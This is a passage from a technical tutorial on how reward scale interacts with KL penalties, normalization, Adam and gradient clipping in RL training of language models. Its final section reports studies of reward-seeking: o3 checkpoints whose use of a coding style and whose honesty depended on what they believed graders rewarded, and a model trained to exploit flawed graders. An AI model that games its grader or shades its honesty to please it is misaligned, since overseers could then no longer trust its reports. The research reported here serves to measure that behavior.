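3. The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when π equals π\*.

Physicists have long used the same formula, which they call the Boltzmann distribution. Dymetman notes that control theorists derived it in the 2000s and that language-model researchers later rediscovered it largely on their own.

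Reward enters the formula only as r/β, so multiplying all rewards by 7 has the same effect as dividing β by 7. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because Z cancels it.

For a task with a payoff of c for success and 0 for failure, the tilt adds c/β to the log odds of success. In the running example, the weight h is the log odds, and both tasks start at h = 0. With β = 1, the best policy for A has h = 1, a success rate of 73 percent. For B it has h = 100, a success rate so close to 100 percent that no run would ever sample a failure. Multiplying all rewards by 7 raises A's final success rate from 73 to 99.9 percent.

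The updates show how this happens. With the penalty included, the average gradient for either task is

p(1 − p) · (c − βh)

where p is the current success rate. At the start h is 0, so the penalty contributes nothing and the first updates are still 0.0025 for A and 0.25 for B. The penalty then grows with h until it cancels the payoff at h = c/β. Task A stops improving at 73 percent however long the run lasts.

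Raising the success rate from 50 to 100 percent would increase A's average reward by 0.5, but it would also add log 2, or 0.69, to the KL divergence. At β = 1, the added penalty is larger than the added reward. For B, the same change adds 50 to the average reward and the same 0.69 to the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that reaching full success never requires a KL divergence above −log p_ref, where p_ref is the starting success rate. A large enough reward therefore always outweighs the penalty, unless the reference model never succeeds.

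The same paper recommends choosing β from a target success rate, since β has no obvious meaning by itself. With a payoff of 1, a β of 0.23 should take a model from 10 percent success to 90 percent, and a β of 0.46 should take it from 50 percent to 90 percent. With a payoff of 100, the values are 23 and 46.

At a small β, both tasks in the running example end near 100 percent and the payoff seems not to matter. It still matters for hard prompts. Suppose the reference model succeeds once in a million attempts and β is 0.1. The best policy then succeeds 2 percent of the time for a payoff of 1 and practically always for a payoff of 100. (A real run might never sample the first success, in which case neither payoff would have any effect.)

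### The same trade-off with an entropy bonus

The entropy H of a policy π is the average of −log π(y) over its answers y, and it is highest when all answers are equally likely. With k possible answers, the KL divergence from a uniform reference is log k − H, so an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a policy that picks answers uniformly at random. If the bonus is τH, where τ is the temperature, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to e^(r(y)/τ), where r(y) is the answer's reward.

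With two possible answers and τ = 1, the success rates are again 73 percent for A and almost 100 percent for B. The success rate now also depends on the number of wrong answers. If one answer in 1,000 is correct, a payoff of 1 at τ = 1 gives a success rate of only 0.3 percent, and reaching 90 percent requires lowering the temperature to about 0.11. A KL penalty avoids this problem if the reference model is sensible, because such a model already gives most of the wrong answers very little probability.

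In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) presented a method for controlling robots. They left the temperature τ out of their formulas because dividing the rewards by τ has the same effect, so the reward scale acts as an inverse temperature. They varied this scale on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. When rewards were small, the policy stayed nearly random and failed to make use of them. Large rewards made it learn quickly at first, but it then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in poor solutions for lack of exploration. The best scale ranged from 5 for Ant and three simpler robots to 20 for a humanoid, and it was the only setting they had to tune for each task.

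Later that year, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, replaced the manual tuning with a target for the entropy. After each batch, the code adjusts the temperature by

τ ← τ − λ · (H − H_target)

where λ is a step size. If the policy is more random than the target, the temperature falls, and if it is less random, the temperature rises. Suppose the target is 0.58, the entropy of a policy that succeeds 73 percent of the time at a task with two answers. With a payoff of 1 the temperature settles at 1, and with a payoff of 100 it settles at 100. The policy is the same in both cases. On the simulated robots, automatic tuning worked about as well as a temperature chosen separately for each task.

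This removes the effect of the overall reward scale but not of relative reward size, because all situations share one temperature and the target applies to their average entropy. If A and B are in the same run with an average target of 0.58, the temperature settles near 66. Task B then ends at 82 percent and A at 50.4 percent, because the policy meets the target by being random where little reward depends on its choice.

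### Where the penalty enters the calculation

These results hold if the penalty competes with the reward at its original size. Normalization can change the reward's size before the two meet.

When PPO code subtracts the penalty from the reward, a correct answer to task A has an adjusted reward of 1 − β log(π/π_ref), and a wrong one has 0 − β log(π/π_ref). Any later division scales the payoff and the penalty equally, so their ratio stays the same. At β = 1 and a success rate of 73 percent, the adjusted reward is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62 for a correct answer and 0 + 0.62 = 0.62 for a wrong one. Neither answer has an advantage, so the average update is zero. For task B at the same success rate, the adjusted reward is still 99 higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one, so training continues to raise the success rate toward 100 percent.

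This is true even if the code then divides by the spread within each prompt. The division makes A and B improve at the same speed, but they still stop at different success rates. Dividing at this point also keeps the updates from fading out. As A approaches 73 percent, the difference between the adjusted rewards shrinks, but the division scales it back up, so the policy keeps overshooting the best value by an amount that depends on the step size.

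Capping or rescaling rewards before subtracting the penalty changes the trade-off. If the code caps rewards at 1, B also stops at 73 percent. If it divides them by a fixed 43, roughly their initial spread in the running example, the payoffs become 0.023 and 2.3. With β = 1, A ends at 50.6 percent and B at 91 percent.

GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss, so β is weighed against normalized advantages, which no longer depend on the payoff. Raising B's payoff therefore can't offset the penalty, and only changing β can make the penalty weaker or stronger.

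An entropy bonus raises the same issue. In *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization*, Liu, Gu and Liu (2020) observe that the ratio of temperature to reward scale determines how much a policy explores. Standard PPO adds the bonus to the loss. Their variant also counts the entropy of later steps as reward, so any normalization would apply to that part of the bonus as well as to the payoff.

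When normalization is batch-wide and the entropy bonus is added to the loss afterward, a highly rewarded task can change how random the policy is on other tasks. In the running example, the shared divisor of 35.4 reduces A's payoff to 0.028. At a temperature of 0.1, the bonus then holds A near 57 percent while B is still half solved. Once the policy has mastered B, the divisor shrinks and A can improve further. If A were alone in the batch, the divisor would start at 0.5 and the bonus would hardly restrain A.

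### How GRPO's success rate develops under a KL penalty

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives what happens when GRPO's division by the spread meets a KL penalty in the loss. The analysis covers right-or-wrong rewards and leaves out the ratio clip. It uses the exact mean and spread of the rewards instead of estimates from a group, and it assumes that each round of training finds the best policy for the current advantages. One round works as follows:

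1. If the old policy succeeds with probability p, a correct answer's normalized advantage exceeds a wrong answer's by 1/√(p(1 − p)), whatever the payoff.
2. The exponential tilt gives the new policy, with this gap in place of the payoff. The new log odds are h_new = h_ref + 1/(β√(p(1 − p))).

The reference model stays fixed, so every round starts again from h_ref and only the gap changes. With β = 1 and a start at 50 percent, the formula gives these values for a payoff of 1, 100 or any other size:

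| Round | Success rate before | Gap in advantage | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 3.1 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 4.9 | 0.99 |

After the fourth round, the success rate is above 0.9999. With a payoff of 1, it would have stopped at 0.73 if the rewards had not been divided by their spread. As the policy improves, its rewards vary less, so dividing by their spread gives the reward more weight. Vojnovic and Yun describe this as an effective penalty of β times the spread. In the table, that penalty falls from 0.5 in the first round to about 0.2 in the third, as the policy moves away from the reference model.

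A stronger penalty can stop this. Starting from 50 percent, the recurrence settles below 100 percent only if β is above about 1.5. With β = 2, it rises to 73 percent, then 76 percent, and stays there, again for any payoff.

Mroueh proves that if the recurrence settles, the success rate is higher than the reference model's. But it doesn't always settle. With β = 5 and a starting rate of 0.1 percent, the success rate rises to 35 percent, falls to 0.15 percent and then rises to 14 percent. A rare success has a huge advantage, so the policy jumps. The spread of rewards is then much larger, which makes the penalty strong enough to pull the policy almost all the way back.

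The assumptions are also least realistic at low starting success rates. From 1 percent, the recurrence with β = 1 reaches 99.6 percent in a single round. But at that 1 percent rate, 92 percent of actual groups of eight answers would contain no success, and no answer could have an advantage above 2.65.

Mroueh compared the theory with a real run that used GRPO to train a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, with β = 0.1 and groups of 16. Average success on the test questions rose from 21 to 37.5 percent. The recurrence predicts almost 100 percent for a prompt that starts at 21 percent, so it poorly predicts the result of a run of ordinary length. Success rates on individual test questions matched the recurrence better. Some rose quickly to 100 percent, some oscillated, and those for questions the model never solved at the start barely moved.

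### GRPO's own penalty is a different one

The recurrence uses the exact KL divergence, but standard GRPO code doesn't. For each sampled answer it computes

π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

which is an unbiased estimate of KL(π, π_ref) as long as the policy hasn't changed since it produced the answers. Training uses the gradient of this expression, however, and Vojnovic and Yun show that at a stable policy the gradient is that of the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref, π). They doubt that this was intended.

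The two divergences treat wrong answers differently. Eliminating them adds at most 0.69 to KL(π, π_ref) for a start at 50 percent, but the reverse divergence grows without limit as their probability goes to zero. GRPO's actual penalty therefore never allows a success rate of exactly 100 percent. For two possible answers and very large groups, Vojnovic and Yun find that the policy is stable when the success rate p satisfies

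p · (1 − (1 − p)/(β√(p(1 − p)))) = p_ref

With β = 1 and p_ref = 0.5, the solution is 85 percent, or 71 percent in groups of two. Neither result depends on the size of the payoff.

Mean-centering without the division makes the payoff size matter again. The fraction in the equation becomes c(1 − p)/β, and the policy is stable at 71 percent for A and 99.5 percent for B. Group size also matters. In groups of four, A stops at 67 percent with Dr. GRPO and 71 percent with RLOO, because their advantages differ by a constant factor. That factor is harmless without a penalty but changes the final policy when there is one.

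The next table collects the final success rates for β = 1, a start at 50 percent and very large groups.

| Treatment of reward and penalty | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| No normalization, exact KL | 73% | almost 100% |
| KL subtracted from reward, then per-prompt normalization | 73% | almost 100% |
| Mean-centering only, then GRPO's penalty in the loss | 71% | 99.5% |
| Per-prompt normalization, then exact KL in the loss | almost 100% | almost 100% |
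| Per-prompt normalization, then GRPO's penalty in the loss | 85% | 85% |

These differences shrink at the values of β that people use. Vojnovic and Yun mention that the training library TRL had a default of 0.04 in early 2025. With that value, the last row rises to 99.96 percent, and even groups of two reach 98 percent. Such a penalty hardly limits success on a prompt that the model already solves half the time, whatever the payoff.

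To test whether reward size affects the trade-off with the penalty in a given run, you can compute the gradient on one batch, multiply every reward by 10, and compute it again. If the gradient's direction changes, reward size matters; if not, the code has removed the reward's size before weighing it against the penalty. The test needs a checkpoint from partway through training, because the KL penalty's gradient is zero on the untrained policy. It should use the raw gradient rather than the weight change, since optimizers such as Adam rescale updates.

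### Runs without a KL penalty

If the KL coefficient β is zero and there is no entropy bonus, no other term is weighed against the reward, so its size affects at most the speed of training unless tasks conflict. Dymetman cites two 2025 proposals to drop the KL penalty as needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning.

Without it, every policy that gives only correct answers has the same average reward, whether the policy uses one solution or a hundred. The objective doesn't favor any of them, so the training process determines which one the model ends up with.

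*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models this process for GRPO. It sorts the possible answers to a prompt into correct and wrong approaches and gives each approach its own weight. With an accurate checker, the share of wrong answers falls toward zero, and late in training it is approximately 4/(η²t²), where η is the step size and t is the number of updates. For η = 0.01 and 2,000 updates this gives 1 percent, which matches the 99 percent success rate the running example reaches at that point with per-prompt normalization.

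The correct approaches meanwhile compete with each other. If yᵢ is the share of approach i among the correct answers, it changes at a rate proportional to

yᵢ · (yᵢ − Σ yⱼ²)

Suppose three correct approaches earn the same reward and have shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent. The squares of the shares sum to 0.38, so only the first approach grows, and its share eventually reaches 100 percent because it was the most common at the start. If rewards are only mean-centered, a payoff of 100 would speed this up but would not change which approach takes over.

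In this theoretical model, the takeover comes from how gradient steps act on the weights. If each update instead maximized the advantage minus a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy, all correct approaches would grow by the same factor and keep their relative shares. Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with a checker that made deliberate errors. The results support the predictions about wrong answers more than the predictions about diversity. The theoretical model also leaves out the fact that different approaches share weights in a real network.

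### Small β, large payoffs and the loss of diversity

Under the exponential tilt, a weak KL penalty shouldn't reduce diversity. The formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a prompt by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same as in the reference model. As β approaches zero, the best policy becomes the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. Dymetman argues that training often fails to reach this policy because the network may be unable to represent it. When β is small, the best policy the network can represent is the one that succeeds most often, and the easiest way to achieve that may be to repeat a few memorized answers.

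Dymetman illustrates the argument with a toy experiment in which the policy writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The reference model succeeds 35 percent of the time. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't compare the last token with the first. Dymetman kept the payoff at 1 and lowered β step by step. Only the ratio of payoff to β matters, so the results also apply to raising the payoff with β fixed at 1.

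| Payoff divided by β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | One has 37%, about 19 share most of the probability |
| 5 | 1.10 | Three have 97% together |
| 10 | 0.22 | One has 97% |
| 100 | 0.04 | One has 99.6% |

The three surviving sequences in the second row each repeat a single token, which this policy can do reliably. The policy ended at a total variation distance of about 0.67 from the filtered reference model, on a scale from 0 (identical policies) to 1. It could have stayed much closer, since the best policy of the same type that Dymetman found had a distance of 0.37.

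A policy that could see both earlier tokens, and so could represent the filtered model exactly, also collapsed when the payoff was large compared with β. The path that training takes therefore contributes to the collapse, along with the limits of the network. The experiment is tiny, and Dymetman presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. The prediction is consistent with reports that training on right-or-wrong rewards makes language models more accurate on a single attempt but sometimes less likely to find a solution in many attempts.

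If rewards aren't rescaled during training, setting B's reward to 100 therefore risks as much loss of diversity as dividing β by 100 for that task. Raising β to 100 for the whole run would compensate on B but hold A at about 50 percent, so an engineer who wants the penalty to restrain both tasks equally needs a separate β for each.

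## Check what the optimizer does with a larger gradient

The optimizer turns the gradient into a change in the weights. The running example used plain gradient ascent, the simplest optimizer and the one most sensitive to reward size. Most runs that train language models use Adam or its variant AdamW, which largely cancel any factor that multiplies every reward.

### Plain gradient ascent and Adam

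Plain gradient ascent multiplies the gradient g by a learning rate α, which is the step size in the earlier formulas. If nothing normalizes the rewards and the loss contains no penalty, multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as raising α from 0.01 to 0.1. Task A then reaches a 99 percent success rate after about 1,100 updates instead of 11,000, and the first step for B grows from 0.25 to 2.5.

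Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed dividing each step by a running measure of the size of past gradients. For every weight separately, Adam keeps an average of the gradients and an average of their squares:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Both start at zero, so at update t the code divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ to correct for the missing history. With the corrected values m̂ and v̂, the step is

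Δθ = α · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so m covers roughly the last 10 gradients and v the last 1,000. The small constant ε prevents division by zero and is unrelated to the ε in PPO's clip. If the gradient is steady, m̂ equals √v̂ and the weight moves by α, however large the gradient is. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m̂ stays near zero and the steps are shorter.

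Plain gradient ascent, usually called SGD, is still a realistic choice. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared it with AdamW on Qwen3 and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. With long answers allowed, the larger Qwen3 model averaged 70.0 percent with SGD and 69.5 percent with AdamW over six mathematics and science benchmarks, while the smaller one averaged 56.8 percent with SGD and 58.2 percent with AdamW. On programming tasks, SGD was ahead by more than 8 percentage points on the first attempt. SGD needed a much larger learning rate, and in an SGD run the reward scale matters as much as the learning rate.

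In the GRPO runs, SGD changed only 0.01 to 0.16 percent of the weights, compared with 8 to 13 percent for AdamW. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that SGD's updates are so small that rounding erases most of them. If so, larger rewards would also increase the number of weights that change.

### Why a common factor cancels

Fontana and colleagues prove that AdamW cancels a factor c on all rewards if the loss contains no penalty. The argument for mean-centered advantages is short:

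1. Every advantage grows by the factor c, so the gradient becomes cg.
2. The average m is a weighted sum of gradients and becomes cm. The average v is a weighted sum of squares and becomes c²v.
3. The step becomes α · cm̂ / (c√v̂ + ε), which equals α · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε/c).

If ε is negligible, c cancels out. The first update then produces the same policy as it would without c. With the same random numbers, that policy samples the same answers, so the argument applies to every later update. AdamW also shrinks all weights slightly at each update, but this weight decay doesn't depend on the gradient.

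Adam likewise cancels fixed differences in the average size of advantages. This may explain why, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), an 8-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW performed similarly with per-prompt normalization, batch-wide normalization and mean-centering alone. Dividing by the spread also had only a small effect on the relative sizes of advantages, as in the earlier comparisons with right-or-wrong rewards, because the spreads of two groups of 16 that each mix right and wrong answers differ by at most a factor of about 2.

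### When the factor matters after all

The first step of the proof fails if the loss includes a KL penalty or entropy bonus, because that term's gradient doesn't grow with the reward. Adam divides the sum of that gradient and the reward gradient by one number, which doesn't change their relative size. A larger reward therefore still gains influence relative to the penalty or bonus.

The constant ε can also make the step depend on the size of the gradient. According to Fontana and colleagues, PyTorch uses 10⁻⁸ by default, but some reinforcement learning code uses 10⁻⁵. Gradients for single weights of a language model can be tiny. In one run by Mukherjee and colleagues, √v had a standard deviation of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ across weights. The next table shows the step, as a fraction of the learning rate, for a weight with a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷.

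| ε | Original rewards | Rewards multiplied by 100 | Growth of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.1 times |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 50 times |

With ε = 10⁻⁵, Adam behaves almost like plain gradient ascent for this weight. Khatri and colleagues set ε to 10⁻¹⁵ to avoid the problem.

The proof also assumes that the factor is the same throughout the run. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, analyze a gradient that has long been steady and then jumps to k times its size. At the nth update after the jump, the step in learning rates is

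(β₁ⁿ + k(1 − β₁ⁿ)) / √(β₂ⁿ + k²(1 − β₂ⁿ))

If someone multiplies all rewards by 100 in the middle of a run, the next step is 3.3 learning rates long. The steps grow to 6.6 learning rates at the twelfth update, are still 3.2 at the hundredth, and return to almost 1 after a few thousand. This happens because m adjusts to the new gradients much faster than v.

Dividing all rewards by 100 has a longer effect. Once m has adjusted, the steps are about 1 percent of their normal length, and they take about 8,100 updates to return to half their normal length. That is more than the 7,400 updates in the longest run of the 8-billion-parameter model by Khatri and colleagues.

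This can happen without anyone editing the rewards. While the policy is learning task B, B's gradients increase v for every weight that tasks A and B share. After the policy has mastered B, only A's gradients remain, but Adam still divides them by a number that reflects B's. B's gradients usually fade gradually, which makes the slowdown less abrupt.

Ellis and colleagues propose resetting the counter t, but not m and v, whenever PPO collects a new batch. The corrections 1 − βᵗ then apply to the jump as they would at the start of training, and the step never rises much above one learning rate. With DQN on a set of ten Atari games, resetting t raised the score from 28.8 to 65.7 percent of human performance. It also improved PPO on Atari and on the survival game Craftax.

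### One rare, very large reward

Suppose the policy succeeds at B once in 1,000 attempts, and the gradient for B's weight has always been zero because every attempt so far has failed. Then one attempt in a group of four succeeds. With mean-centering only, the gradient is 0.1875 times the payoff. The table gives the success rate that follows from this one group, with α = 0.01.

| Payoff | Plain gradient ascent | Adam |
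|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100% | 0.137% |
| 100 | 0.121% | 0.137% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 0.137% |

Under Adam, the payoff makes no difference. The spike sets m to 0.1g and √v to √0.001 · g, so the weight moves by

(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) = 0.1/√0.001 ≈ 3.2

learning rates. Kingma and Ba present this as the upper limit for any single step, but the sustained jump that Ellis and colleagues analyze exceeds it.

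The weight keeps moving after the spike because m fades gradually. By Fontana and colleagues' formula, each later step is β₁/√β₂, or about 0.9, times the one before. If no other gradient arrives, the steps total about 32 learning rates, and the table includes all of them. This momentum also weakens PPO's ratio clip. In the earlier example, B had no gradient in the third and fourth updates on a batch, but Adam would have kept moving its weight past the limit.

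Making a rare reward much larger can also slow down everything else that the same weights have to learn, without strengthening the push toward the reward. Suppose task A supplies a steady gradient to a weight, and task B adds a single gradient 100 times as large. Once the momentum has faded, A's steps are about 30 percent of their normal length, and after 1,000 updates they have recovered only to 46 percent. If B's gradient is 10,000 times as large, A's steps fall to 0.3 percent.

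### What Adam does not erase

Adam works on the sum of all the gradients in a batch, so it cannot equalize the effects of different tasks on weights they share. The table compares the first update for a weight that only one task uses with the first update for a weight that A and B share, again with α = 0.01.

| Weight | Plain gradient ascent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Used only by A | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
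| Used only by B | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Shared: part from A | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| Shared: part from B | 0.25 | 0.0099 |

Adam removes the factor of 100 when A and B use separate weights, because each weight has its own divisor. The factor remains on a weight they share, where both gradients have the same divisor. If A pulls this weight down and B pulls it up, the weight goes up. In a language model, most weights affect many tasks, though not equally, so the effective ratio between A and B probably lies between 1 and 100.

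Raising only B's reward to 1,000 leaves the shared weight's total step at 0.01 but reduces A's part to a tenth. Batch-wide normalization also shrinks A's part when A and B are in the same batch. If they arrive in alternate batches, normalizing each batch removes the ratio between their contributions, but Adam preserves it because its divisor covers about 1,000 updates.

Whether a factor applies to the whole batch or to one prompt therefore matters more than its size. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on agents that inspect very large images, makes the same distinction in a proof, where a single scale for the whole batch changes only the length of the step.

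Equal rewards and equal advantages don't give tasks equal weight. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, trained three models with GRPO on batches that sampled every task equally. The squared length of the gradient was up to 33 times larger for simple arithmetic than for harder mathematics, so the length was up to 5.7 times larger, as if arithmetic had a learning rate up to 5.7 times as high. Arithmetic nevertheless improved least in the second half of training.

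Within a task, larger advantages went along with larger gradients, but differences in advantages, success rates, or the lengths of prompts and answers did not explain why gradient sizes differed between tasks. Average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons when training sampled large-gradient tasks more often. Setting the rewards at 1 for A and 100 for B therefore doesn't guarantee that B counts exactly 100 times as much, so an engineer who wants that ratio has to measure each task's gradient.

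### Gradient-norm clipping

Many runs limit the length of the gradient before passing it to the optimizer. The length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of squares over all weights. If it exceeds a limit C, the code rescales the whole gradient:

g ← g · C/‖g‖

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a limit of 0.5 for two games. The limit is 1.0 in a configuration NVIDIA documents for its NeMo RL library and in the mathematics runs in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026).

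In the running example, the gradient is 0.25 for A's weight and 25 for B's, so its norm is about 25. Clipping the norm to 1 multiplies both parts by 0.04, which leaves 0.01 for A and 1 for B. The ratio is still 100, but A's part is 96 percent smaller. In a batch without B, the norm would have been 0.25 and A's gradient would not have been clipped. Raising B's reward to 1,000 would shrink A's part by another factor of 10 without increasing B's.

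If A and B come in separate batches, the code clips B's gradient from 25 to 1 and leaves A's at 0.25, which reduces the ratio from 100 to 4. As with PPO's minibatches, the result depends on how the data loader mixes the tasks.

Adam can undo a reduction that is the same in every batch, but not one that affects only some batches. Clipping is therefore another way that multiplying all rewards by the same factor can change training. If gradient norms alternate between 0.2 and 2, clipping at 1 changes them to 0.2 and 1. If all rewards are multiplied by 10, the norms become 2 and 20 and both are clipped to 1, so the weaker batches count five times as much relative to the stronger ones as they did before.

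Clipping also limits how much a rare reward shrinks later steps. If A's steady gradient is 0.25 and B adds a single gradient of 25, a limit of 1 cuts the spike to four times A's gradient. A's later steps then keep 99 percent of their length, compared with 30 percent without clipping.

To test whether a run is sensitive to reward scale, you can train for a few updates from the same checkpoint with a fresh optimizer, once with the original rewards and once with rewards ten times as large, then compare the weight changes. If the second run loads the saved averages, it has to multiply m by 10 and v by 100, or the test will measure the effect of the sudden change in scale instead. Logging the gradient norm before clipping shows how often clipping applies and which tasks are in the affected batches.

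### The audit in one table

The table shows the results of the whole audit for tasks A and B, assuming the code doesn't cap rewards, ε is negligible, norm clipping rarely applies and each batch contains both tasks. The last column refers to weights that the tasks share.

| Configuration | Does a common factor matter with plain gradient ascent? | Does it matter with Adam? | Does the ratio of 100 survive? |
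|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | Yes, like a learning rate | No | Yes |
| PPO with batch-wide normalization | Only through the critic | Only through the critic | Yes |
| Standard GRPO | No | No | No |
| Mean-centering only | Yes, like a learning rate | No | Yes |
| Standard GRPO, KL term in the loss | No | No | No |
| Mean-centering only, KL term in the loss | Yes, and it changes the final policy | Yes, and it changes the final policy | Yes |

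The TRL library's defaults correspond to the third row. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *GRPO Trainer*, TRL divides by the group's standard deviation and now sets the KL coefficient to 0 by default. *GRPO Trainer* warns that without the division, update size depends directly on the raw reward scale and on what is in the batch. With Adam, the dependence on the overall reward scale mostly disappears.

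## Decide whether the policy could have learned to respond to payoff size

The audit shows how strongly a reward of 100 changed the weights compared with a reward of 1. It doesn't show whether the finished policy acts differently when a prompt offers 100 points instead of 1. Training can teach the policy such a response only if it meets three conditions:

1. The policy can see the payoff size, or something that indicates it.
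2. The best action depends on the payoff size.
3. The comparison that shows which action is better survives normalization.

Tasks A and B in the running example fail the first two because neither prompt states a payoff, and success is the best outcome whatever the payoff size.

### Reward as an update and reward as a goal

In policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, reward determines how an update changes the weights, and the policy need not observe it or come to value it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that policies trained with these methods are usually not trying to maximize their reward, though people often describe them that way.

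Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The updates strengthen whatever computations led the robot to do this, such as recognizing trash and picking it up. The robot may later learn that the button exists and what it does. But no update has strengthened a tendency to try to get the button pressed, so Turner sees no reason why the robot would press it.

Training selects policies that earn a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then policies that seek reward, the goal or red objects all score the same. Some theorems guarantee convergence to the policy with the highest reward, but they assume far more exploration than a real agent can do.

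Turner's claim is only about what an agent primarily values, and Turner expects capable agents to have some weaker values around reward. The essay also leaves open what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model's pretraining text discusses exams, scores and graders, so the model may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

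Payoff sensitivity is a pattern of behavior, so it doesn't depend on how this debate ends. A policy can learn to check its work twice whenever a prompt offers 100 points, just as it learns to answer in French when a prompt is in French, and it doesn't have to value points to do so.

### How the payoff size can reach the policy

The simplest way to show the policy the payoff is to write it in the prompt. The stated number has to vary independently of the task. If every prompt for task A lists 1 point and every prompt for task B lists 100, the policy can learn a separate behavior for each task and ignore the number.

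Rewards from earlier attempts can also appear in the context. Suppose one of two buttons pays 1 and the other pays 0, and a coin flip decides which one pays before each session of ten presses. A policy that can't see its past rewards earns 5 per session on average. A policy that can see them can press at random once, then stay with that button if it paid or switch if it didn't, and earn 9.5 on average. Policy-gradient training favors the second policy, which uses reward as information even though its weights stay fixed during a session. If some sessions pay 100 per press, the policy can also learn from the first payment how much the paying button will pay for the rest of the session.

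A model may also form beliefs about how it is graded without being shown a number. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such beliefs change behavior. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, automatic graders reward list comprehensions, a compact Python notation, while another authority, such as the user, prefers ordinary loops. The other set reverses these preferences. They measured the grader gap, which is how much more often the model uses list comprehensions when it believes the grader rewards them.

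They applied this measure to checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, before any safety training. The grader gap grew from early to late checkpoints, but the gap stayed near zero when the documents set two non-grader authorities against each other. In two tests late in the run, one tempting the model to break a promise and the other to falsify a report, its honesty also depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the measure, they applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flawed graders. For the notation described above, the gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

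*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a similar trend, in which capability training made a model follow hints about reward more and direct instructions less. Both results show that information about reward can steer a policy, but not that the policy values reward for its own sake, since Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model that seeks approval only as a means to something else. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains that behavior in training can't settle that question because several motivations would produce highly rewarded behavior.

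These experiments also varied which behavior earns reward, not how much it earns. A model that does whatever its grader prefers might do so equally for 1 point and for 100. Whether a model responds to payoff size may also depend on what it pursues. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* distinguishes an AI that wants a high reward on the current task from one that wants strong reinforcement of each action. The first would have reason to treat 100 points as more important than 1, but under standard GRPO the second would not, because successes at A and B both get an advantage of +1.

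### When a larger payoff justifies more effort

Seeing the payoff makes no difference to the best action unless more effort has a cost. Let x be the effort that the policy puts into an answer, for instance in thousands of tokens of reasoning, and let its chance of success be 1 − e^(−x). One unit of effort gives a success rate of 63 percent, two give 86 percent and three give 95 percent. If each unit costs 0.1 and success pays R, the average net reward is

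R · (1 − e^(−x)) − 0.1x

The best effort is where one more bit of effort adds exactly as much expected payoff as it costs. The derivative is R · e^(−x) − 0.1, which is zero at

x = ln(R/0.1)

| | Payoff of 1 | Payoff of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best effort | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Success rate at that effort | 90% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that effort | 0.23 | 0.69 |

A payoff 100 times as large therefore justifies three times the effort. Each doubling of the payoff adds 0.69 units of effort. If the payoff is below 0.1, the best choice is not to try. Only the ratio of the payoff to the penalty on effort matters, so multiplying both by 100 would leave the best effort at 2.3. *e1* (Kleinman, Trager and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes the ideal use of reasoning as maximizing the task reward minus a penalty for every token.

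Without a penalty for effort, the best policy tries as hard as it can whether the payoff is 1 point or 100. During training, a policy can still try harder for 100 points if the code only subtracts the group mean, because the policy then learns faster on prompts that offer 100. This difference fades as training continues, and per-prompt normalization prevents it.

A policy can learn to respond to payoff size without a penalty on effort if questions share a limited effort budget. Suppose one attempt contains two questions, worth 1 and 100 points, and the policy has 6 units of effort for both. The best split gives 0.7 units to the first question and 5.3 to the second, for success rates of 50 and 99.5 percent. With equal payoffs, each question would get 3 units. The policy can learn the best split because one score covers both questions, so dividing effort badly loses points. If each question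 is a separate prompt with its own token limit, effort on one doesn't reduce the effort available for the other.

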